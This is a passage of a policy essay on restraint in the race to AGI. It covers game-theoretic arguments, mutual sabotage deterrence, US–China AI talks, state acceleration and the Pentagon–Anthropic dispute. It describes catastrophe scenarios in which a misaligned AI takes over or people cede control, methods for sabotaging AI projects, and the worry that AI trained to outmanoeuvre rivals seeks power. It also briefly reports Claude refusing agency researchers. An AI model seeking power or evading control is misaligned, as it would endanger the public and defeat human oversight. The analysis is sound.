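Greenwood's finding concerns agreements, so it does not rule out a government deciding that it does not want a technology, as Nixon did. A treaty can also limit how many weapons a country builds without stopping the technology. But the finding suggests that negotiators could achieve little on AGI until American leaders began to doubt that they wanted it.

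### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give such leaders reasons for doubt by arguing that racing to AGI is against a state's own interest. At first they grant what supporters of a race believe: AGI is feasible soon, it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who controls it, and a rival is racing or soon will be. They then revise the payoffs in two steps. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes for one state.

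| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the risks | After doubting the decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step lowers the value of a race between two states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AGI could cause a catastrophe: an AI with the wrong goals takes over; a person or group misuses an obedient one; a rival starts a preventive war; a series of disruptions overwhelms society; or people gradually hand over control because competition rewards it. Better methods for making AI do what its designers intend would prevent only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take longer to build than a race allows.

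A race would also make technical safety research less effective. Many safety researchers test whether a system is dangerous, but these tests help little unless the developer can stop when a system fails. If racing doubled the pace of development, researchers would also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaced it.

The second step in the argument is to lower the estimated value of winning. A state may need a very large lead over its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and rivals can shorten that lead by stealing its models. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out a determined major power. An intelligence explosion might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control.

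Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In the last column, if the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. The argument therefore depends on their further claims that cooperation has benefits of its own and that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If cooperation raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state should hold back once it thought its rival more than 50% likely to do so. The result is a stag hunt, much like the one in *The Manhattan Trap*.

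They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic because no government is bound to race regardless of what others do.

#### Three dangers for the racer

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the argument to the United States and China. They warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of superintelligence. Two of the three wrote the earlier paper, so this one develops the same case and is not independent support for it.

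A race to build AGI could push states, especially those that fear falling behind, to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, two governments could also each believe they were ahead and enter a war expecting to win.

A state might not attack just to stop a rival's AI project. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and China or the United States seems unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. An attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Disbelief in superintelligence therefore makes a preventive war less likely, but it also leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Informing officials could make them more careful, but also more afraid of rival states.

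Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a lead and then use part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead this way. They see little sign of concern for safety in the Trump administration. They recommend that states share methods of keeping AI under control, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

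Both papers make a good case that a well-informed government should hold back if it can expect its rival to do the same. They are weaker as forecasts of what governments will do. Trump heard similar warnings in September 2026 and still refused to slow AI development.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might also hold back because it expects others to sabotage its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

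Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to try to stop a superintelligence project before it is finished. Rivals have reason to fear the AI whether or not its makers keep control of it, and they could respond in several ways:

1. **Espionage.** Agents learn what the project is doing and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders tamper with the data or the model, or hackers make chips fail more often, so that training goes badly for no obvious reason.
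3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or its power supply, or delete code.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or power plants.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

These threats can deter only if each side knows roughly what the other is building and can tell a data centre training a dangerous system from one answering customers' questions. Each side must also know that the other is watching and willing to act. Hendrycks and colleagues think watching is easy at present, because a single undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would give spies access to most AI companies.

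The state that wants dominance would then be paying for an enormous project that others would probably disable before it was ready. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a 14% risk of sabotage was enough to make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Hendrycks and colleagues do not think building underground would protect the project. It would take three to five times as long, bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. They believe the standoff already exists and needs only careful maintenance.

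The restraint they propose is narrow. They want no state to bid for dominance, but they also want the United States to make more chips at home, attract foreign AI scientists and adopt AI-enabled weapons. A government could follow their advice and still speed up much of its AI industry.

#### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

AI improves gradually, so it is unclear which advance should trigger sabotage, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call AI a "moving target". They add that deterrence works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who has not heard of the red line.

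Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to setting a threshold when they define "intelligence recursion" as AI research that runs without people, rather than research in which AI assists them. That boundary is hard to place, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI coding agents may already have begun the process. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defining thresholds is a "wicked problem", meaning one with no single, final solution. They propose that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also offer an idea they call speculative, in which AI systems could do the inspecting and protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it complied.

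Hidden projects are a more lasting problem, because training may eventually not need a single huge site. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that sabotage could slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, since they do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They expect it to buy time and push states towards transparency, and they hope AI inspectors will still be useful when development is less centralised.

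The most serious objection is that cyberattacks could give way to missile strikes. A state-backed project would have far better security than today's companies, and could use many AI agents to find and repair its own weaknesses. If cyberattacks stopped working, a rival would be left with missiles, and it might fire them at the wrong data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because states can prepare better cyberattacks, and that developers should build data centres far from cities. The first argument depends on cyberattackers keeping their advantage over defenders, which AI could change. Remote sites would save lives in an attack, but would not prevent retaliation.

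Under deterrence, states would also want AI systems that could watch and outmanoeuvre a rival, and training for that purpose might encourage the systems to seek power. But a delay would give researchers longer to solve such problems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know which effect is larger.

If the scheme worked, governments would delay superintelligence because they understood its importance, contrary to the original claim. But both sides would have to understand that importance. A government that saw AI as ordinary software would have no reason to threaten a rival's data centres, and would not take such a threat from a rival seriously.

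### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi took a more modest step when they met in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI, with the next exchange due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

Neither the American nor the Chinese statement on the two countries' AI talks limits AI development. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term. Mint's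 *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

The channel could still be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for using it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations would allow. He thinks China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

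Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

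Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi had called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Both versions appear in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that idea to other weapons.

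The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, joking that super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would draft them. Neither KJZZ nor Rediff mentions a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as planned or the summit replaced it.

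Trump changed his tone during a series of technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. KJZZ does not say that the outages changed his mind, but the timing suggests that practical problems with technology may have influenced him more than arguments about superintelligence. Bessent expected the two leaders to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

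### Does AGI meet the conditions for restraint?

The earlier cases point to three conditions that might favour restraint: a state can do without the technology, others can check whether it has stopped, and leaders see the technology as a danger to themselves.

| Case | Could the state do without it? | Could others check? | Did leaders see a danger to themselves? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Yes, it had nuclear weapons | Hardly | Yes, if the weapons spread | Renounced |
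| Soviet biological weapons, after 1972 | Yes, it had nuclear weapons | Hardly | Apparently not enough | Secretly expanded |
| Swedish atomic bomb, 1960s | Yes, it expected American help | Partly | Yes, as a target | Given up |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Largely, as many doubted they would work | Yes, by satellite | Yes, from a costlier arms race | Limited until 2002 |
| AGI, December 2026 | Doubtful | Partly, while training needs huge data centres | Increasingly | Talks |

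The low military value of biological weapons helped, but it was not enough by itself, since the Soviet Union needed them no more than the United States did and still built them. The American decision also shows that a state can stop without any way to check on its rival. Verification matters more when a government will hold back only if others do, which is the position most American officials take on AI.

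AGI falls furthest short on the first condition. Anyone who believes AGI would be decisive also believes that a state could not safely do without it, and unlike anthrax, it would have enormous civilian value. A government might give up a secret weapon with little harm to its economy, but stopping AGI would mean restricting some of its largest companies. Governments would therefore be more likely to show restraint if they doubted that being first is decisive than if they believed more strongly in AGI's power.

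Governments could partly verify compliance with an agreement to restrain AGI development now, but verification will become harder as training needs less hardware. Governments that wanted an agreement would therefore find it easier to negotiate one soon than in ten years.

The sense of danger has changed most quickly. AGI resembles a biological weapon in that it could escape and harm the state that made it. By late 2026 both leaders were speaking publicly about keeping AI under human control. But they have begun to manage only the dangers of accidents and autonomous weapons, and governments can deal with both without slowing companies' progress towards AGI.

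## Could a government programme bring AGI sooner than companies would?

Suppose a government believes AGI is possible, wants to have it first and decides against restraint. Whether it could speed up development depends on what is slowing the companies down. A state can supply electricity much more easily than a missing scientific idea, and its involvement can also slow the work.

### Why money could not have bought a bomb in 1932

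Levin and Maas think that if the US government had spent 4% or even 40% of gross domestic product (GDP) on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Fission was more than six years from discovery, so nobody would have known what to spend the money on. By the time of the Manhattan Project, scientists had divided the problem into tasks such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, each of which could make use of more engineers and money.

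Whether a government can speed up research depends on what the paper calls a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of insights, each building on the last, so hiring a thousand more researchers may not bring the next one any sooner. When the surface area is large, a government can "buy progress". AGI research reaches the "runway" when a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could do a decade or more of work in about three and a half to eight years, the time it took to build the atomic bomb and to land on the Moon, respectively.

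Levin and Maas describe three possibilities:

- The runway lies ahead. Researchers still need some basic discoveries, after which a crash programme would work. In 2020 they thought this the most likely.
- The field is already on the runway. Existing methods would produce AGI if someone supplied enough data and computing power.
- There is no runway. One last theoretical discovery turns existing machines into AGI almost at once, so a huge budget never becomes useful.

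In the first case, they expect governments' incentives to change suddenly. A government gives up little by cooperating as long as it thinks no amount of money would buy AGI within a few years. Each government keeps reassessing this, and once one decides that enough money would, it may start immediately, even if it is unsure of the science, reasoning that its rival can sprint too. A treaty that had worked for years could then fail within months.

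This argument assumes that there will be a recognisable moment when AGI comes within reach, and that only a state could pay for the sprint to build it. If companies are already sprinting, a government can conclude that AGI is within reach and still see no need for its own project.

### Is AI on the runway?

Levin and Maas propose six signs that the runway is near. They call the list rough, and so is the reading of it here.

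| Sign | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers can list the remaining sub-problems | No agreed list |
| They can predict what extra resources will buy | Partly; they can forecast a model's error rate, but not when it becomes AGI |
| Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent | More than in 2020, though companies still compete fiercely for talent |
| Teams can try several approaches at once | Yes, though the leading companies use similar methods |
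| Experiments give quick results | Usually, but the largest training runs take months |
| Well-informed organisations change their behaviour | Companies clearly have; governments much less |

The last sign has changed most. In 2020 Levin and Maas doubted that the field was on the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent over $10 billion a year on research and development. They reasoned that a laboratory with a convincing plan for AGI would have attracted far more money. By that test, the large increase in investment since then suggests that companies have found ways to turn money into progress.

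It doesn't show that money alone will be enough, because companies also build data centres to serve customers who pay for today's systems. Levin and Maas warn that states may also misjudge the runway, as DARPA did with Strategic Computing. They add that the possibility would deserve attention even if nine out of ten sprints were premature. That is true, but those are poor odds for a government deciding whether to pay for a sprint.

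### Can a state still outspend the companies?

Levin and Maas based the cost of a sprint on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which each took 0.4% of GDP at their peaks. That share was roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put it at about $122 billion, and in a $32 trillion economy it would be $128 billion. Berg and Ho also give a higher share for the Apollo years, 0.8%, because they count all of NASA's spending.

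| Spending | Per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Levin and Maas's sprint, 2020 | About $80 billion | 0.4% |
| The same share in 2025 | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak share in 2025 | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four US companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | $720–740 billion | About 2.4% of 2025 GDP |

The last row comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave investors in October. The four companies are therefore investing about six times what a new Manhattan Project would cost at its peak.

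Much of this money pays for ordinary cloud computing, machines that answer customers' questions and Amazon's warehouses rather than frontier AI, and outsiders do not know how the companies divide it. But if only a sixth of it went on developing frontier models, that would match the $122 billion. The total leaves out other large investors such as SpaceX, which planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

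Levin and Maas wanted a sprint to have ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which they thought was more than private companies could provide. Ten times the four companies' spending would be about $7.3 trillion, roughly the whole federal budget. A hundred times would be more than twice US GDP.

A fairer comparison is with a single company's project, since the companies compete and do not share their results. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest company spends $30 billion a year developing frontier models. Ten times that is $300 billion, or 1% of US GDP, which Congress might approve if it were frightened enough. A hundred times is $3 trillion, about a tenth of GDP, which is hard to imagine outside a major war. So a government could probably still outspend one company tenfold, but not a hundredfold.

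Even the tenfold increase in spending might not buy ten times as many chips. Chip factories take years to build, and until new ones opened, a government would be bidding against the companies for the same supply. That would raise prices, and the government would take over some of the work the companies were already doing.

#### If investors lose patience

Government funding would matter more if companies ran short of money. Finance.ua, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in. A year earlier they had a surplus of $36.4 billion. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers in a November 2026 Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six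 months.

By contrast, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the bank itself expects spending of up to $1,163 billion in 2027. If the fund managers are right, a government could bring AGI forward just by keeping construction going after investors stopped. This would be a rescue rather than a crash programme, and officials could justify it as a way to protect jobs or limit bank losses, even if they didn't believe in AGI.

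### What only a state can add

Money is therefore the least distinctive thing a government has to offer. It can do several things that companies cannot do for themselves:

- It can open federal land and speed up permits. Berg and Ho cite an estimate that power plants above 3 gigawatts normally take about five years to build, which they think a government could shorten.
- It can use emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act to give an AI project's orders priority. In jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the examples of the Act's past use are all about physical goods, such as medical supplies and minerals. It would be less use for keeping a researcher in a job.
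- It can provide classified data, which would probably help with intelligence work more than with general reasoning.
- It can improve security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Better protection would preserve an American lead, but it wouldn't make AGI arrive sooner.
- It can pool the companies' computers in one project, which competitors have little reason to do by themselves.

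Pooling computers would have the clearest effect on speed. Berg and Ho estimate that it would multiply the computing power available to the largest project by four or five. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would move the trend forward by about a year. This would be a one-time gain, because a government cannot pool the same computers again.

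They calculated that, with Apollo-scale spending added, an American project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about two years ahead of the earlier trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this if the government directed their output to the project.

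Two years is the most specific estimate of the effect that anyone has offered, but it measures computing power, so it implies an earlier AGI only if a lack of computing power is what holds AGI back. Berg and Ho also note that companies were already on course to buy about as many chips as an Apollo-sized budget would, and spending has risen a great deal since. They warn that developers need time for smaller experiments before a very large run, and that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, could both prompt a national project and cut off its chip supply. They do not count the revenue that pooling would lose, since computers that are training one giant model cannot serve paying customers, whose money helps to fund the next data centre.

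### What state control would cost

State involvement could slow research. A secret project would stop its scientists from publishing and might forbid its teams to talk to one another. Security clearances often take months, and foreign citizens, who include many of the field's best researchers, generally cannot get them. Government purchasing rules could delay equipment orders. Some staff would leave rather than work for the military.

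The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the Chinese government could take over a laboratory more easily than the American government could. But if the best researchers left and the rest spent their time reporting to officials, the laboratory could fall behind despite privileged access to computers. The article says China is more likely to steer its companies through planning, procurement and the allocation of computing power. In the United States, a takeover would also raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution that courts could not settle quickly.

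Whether a government takeover would bring AGI sooner depends partly on how far away AGI is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a takeover halves the pace of research for a year while managers vet staff and merge teams, then raises it to a quarter above the companies' old pace. The state project would take 4.6 years to reach AGI if the companies were five years away, but 2.2 years if they were two years away. It would be faster only if the companies were more than three years away.

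A government is most likely to consider taking over the AI laboratories when it thinks AGI is close, but by then there may be too little time to make up for the disruption. It might still go ahead for the sake of security or control. If its priority were speed, it would do better to take over early, when the case for AGI is least convincing, or to leave the laboratories as they are and help them build.

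### Three ways to organise it

| Form | Who develops AGI | How it could speed AGI up | How it could slow AGI down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single state project | The government, or one group of companies under it | Pools computers and discoveries | Disrupts teams, needs clearances, ends competition |
| Soft nationalisation | Private companies under growing state control | Gives them priority for chips and power | Adds tests and approvals |
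| Partnership like Operation Warp Speed | Competing companies with state backing | Guarantees orders and clears obstacles | Ties companies to contract terms |

A single project is closest to the Manhattan Project, but almost no private nuclear industry existed in 1942. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might control AI laboratories, calls the comparison unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that a roughly hundredfold rise in investment would be enough for AGI and would matter greatly to military competition, but denies that a state takeover follows. If private investors are willing to pay for that increase, the government has less reason to take over.

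Under soft nationalisation, the state controls private developers through contracts, security rules and legal powers without owning them. The Cairo Review describes how this might progress. The government would first demand information, such as test results and reports of large computing clusters. It would then attach conditions to the training or release of certain models. Later it would bring the companies into classified work and give them priority for hardware and electricity. It would seize the companies only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

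Most of these steps give the government more control without speeding up research. Only priority for hardware and power would clearly make research faster. The conditions on release can cause delays. In June 2026, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 because it believed users could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that the problem justified such a broad restriction.

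Public ownership has also gained supporters, but for reasons other than speed. Trump has shown interest in federal stakes in the leading laboratories, and the journalist Ackerman wants to take a dangerous technology away from a few very rich men (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026). R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such proposals and says their supporters usually cite safety, security, protecting jobs and sharing wealth.

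Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is probably the best model for a government that mainly wants speed. Starting in May 2020, the government backed several companies at once, ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and paid for manufacturing to start while trials were still running. Regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. Its makers, Pfizer and BioNTech, had an advance American order worth almost $2 billion but took no American money for development.

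The method suits AGI less well in two respects. A vaccine trial has a measurable result, whereas a government that promised to buy AGI would need a way to test whether what it received was AGI. Warp Speed also took on a financial risk that vaccine companies were reluctant to bear, whereas AI companies have so far been willing to build at their own risk. Faster permits and priority for scarce equipment would transfer best, and the US government can offer both without calling them an AGI project.

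A partnership could aim at safety rather than speed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes a project in which cleared companies would study the most dangerous systems together, under disclosure rules for the whole American industry.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

All three forms need companies and officials to work together, but in 2026 the US government fell out with Anthropic, a leading US developer whose model Claude was already in use on classified networks. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, the Pentagon wanted access to Claude for every lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Talks collapsed in the winter.

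Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the government's terms, according to Claw Times, which summarises a report in *The Atlantic*. On 3 March he instead declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries, and barred its products from Pentagon contracts.

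Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and called it "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The law behind that designation covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers the same risk from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the broader law by two votes to one.

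The Pentagon argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority found this fear reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The majority did not think the company needed to have hostile intentions, but the dissenting judge did.

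Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling lets the Pentagon punish American companies for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

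The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that reaching AGI is not the government's first priority. It was willing to cut ties with Anthropic, a leading developer, over how soldiers could use existing systems. It also found it difficult to cut those ties completely. Freedom Bunker reports that American forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had failed, and The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, the company's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

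The designation restricts what the Pentagon and its contractors may use, so it affects Anthropic's research only through lost business and management time. The company's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. On 19 November Anthropic went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. A company that can raise money on this scale does not need the Pentagon's business to continue towards AGI. Other developers now have a reason to read the terms of any partnership carefully.

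## Should people who expect AGI tell governments about it?

If governments would speed up AGI development once they understood its importance, then explaining it to them could make the danger arrive sooner. The information hazard here is that a government may learn that AGI is worth racing for, whereas the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model concerned how capable each team was.

Warning a government about AGI speeds up development only if the warning changes what the government believes, the new belief makes it accelerate, and the government was not about to learn the same thing from someone else. Szilárd's letter about the atomic bomb shows how hard this is to judge in advance. He was trying to protect the world from a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one.

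### Tomasik's worry

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik wrote that a friend had told him it might be better if few people knew about the idea of an AI arms race. Governments might otherwise take the idea more seriously and start racing earlier, which would leave less time for safety research. Tomasik thought that if open discussion proved too dangerous, people could promote international cooperation without mentioning AI, since there are many other arguments for it.

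He also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each release the same information, it gets out if even one of them wrongly thinks it is harmless. If ten people each have a 10% chance of making that mistake, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Someone about to publish should therefore give some weight to others' decisions not to.

Tomasik's "gut feeling" was that open discussion was not too risky, and he gave five reasons. They have aged differently.

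| Tomasik's reason | Does it hold in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| The idea is hard to contain, since even popular films feature very powerful AI | Yes, more than before; Congress has ordered a study of AGI |
| Governments cannot verify or restrict a technology they do not understand | Yes |
| Governments that learn decades ahead have time to negotiate | Mostly not |
| Few analysts of military arms races worry about discussing them in public | No |
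| Talk of a race makes the need for cooperation clearer | Partly; officials also use it to argue against limits |

Of Tomasik's reasons, the one about timing has held up least well. He thought a government would lose little ground by negotiating while AGI was decades away and most research was public. But the leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, and some of their executives expect AGI within a few years. In RAND's model of repeated choices, a government that thinks AGI is close has less reason to hold back.

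Critics of public talk about arms races are also much easier to find. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, held just as the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Warnings written for the US government can therefore also affect the debate in China.

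Tomasik thought a race between governments might still have one benefit, because a few governments could negotiate limits, whereas a dozen private developers might find it impossible to agree on any. But he also expected private developers to speed up once governments took an interest.

### Two messages: powerful and dangerous

Telling governments about AGI can mean telling them that it would be powerful or that it would be dangerous, and these messages can lead to opposite policies. Holden Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021) describes two ways of thinking about AI that could automate scientific research. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building it too quickly or carelessly, so governments should build trust and discourage heavy investment in AI. In the "competition" frame, who builds it first matters most, so people should help the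 right country or company get ahead.

Karnofsky gives serious weight to both frames, but he fears that people will overrate competition for several reasons:

- People find it more exciting to help the good side beat the bad side than to help everyone avoid a shared disaster, and they are too sure which side is good.
- Speeding up a country's AI development can be lucrative, while caution rarely is.
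- Falling behind a rival is easy to imagine. An AI with the wrong goals sounds like science fiction.

Specialists' disagreement about the danger adds to the problem. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. An official who consults several experts will hear much the same answer from each about whether AGI would be powerful, but may be left without a clear answer about whether its makers could control it.

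The frames sometimes lead to the same policy. Someone worried mainly about safety might want one country to hurry so that it could slow down later without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner made this argument for an American lead.

### Do officials hear one message without the other?

Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", not to adopt European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that a state should give up rules that might slow its companies because outrunning a rival matters most.

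Other officials have heard both messages and still favoured competition. Axios (2025) asked two members of the US-China Commission about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Michael Kuiken agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way", but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. Randall Schriver said he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead. Kuiken's answer addresses which country should have AGI, but the question was about people losing control of it.

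Vice President JD Vance gave a more open answer in May 2025. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between the United States and China ends with AI out of control. When Douthat asked whether the government would pause development if it saw this coming, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Knowing about the danger had not settled the matter for him. Some readers took his answer as proof that the scenario had failed to persuade him, and others were encouraged that he didn't dismiss a pause.

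These cases suggest that "AGI is dangerous" is too vague a warning. An official can take it to mean that AGI would be dangerous in a rival's hands, which is a reason to hurry. A more specific warning, that AGI could harm even the first state to build it, supports restraint. Britain's decision to test models for dangers suggests that some governments respond to this version.

Officials also hear from people with a financial interest in AI. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang warned against fear-based messages and said the worst outcome was to be "left behind". Sam Altman told the same ministers that people, not AI, should run the future. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the criticism that many prominent promoters of a US–China race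 stand to gain from it through investments and looser rules.

### The dispute over who was to blame

In November 2024, the US-China Commission called for an AGI programme, which upset many people worried about AI risk. Some effective altruists, whose movement had supported much of the early work on AI safety, blamed their own community in online discussions. They argued that Aschenbrenner had developed his ideas among them, that influential people had read his essay, and that others in the movement had laid the groundwork before he wrote it. One accused the movement of carelessness and self-importance.

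Others rejected the idea of collective guilt, arguing that most of the movement opposed an arms race and that nobody had made Aschenbrenner call for one. They compared the movement with the physicists of the 1930s, without whom there would have been no atomic bomb, though few people blame all of them for it.

Part of the argument was about export controls, which some people in the movement had supported. Critics thought the controls were a declaration of hostility that made a race more likely, and that anyone who backed them had already accepted a race. This is the better-documented complaint. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government and the research groups CSET and RAND, which helped shape the Biden administration's thinking. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder.

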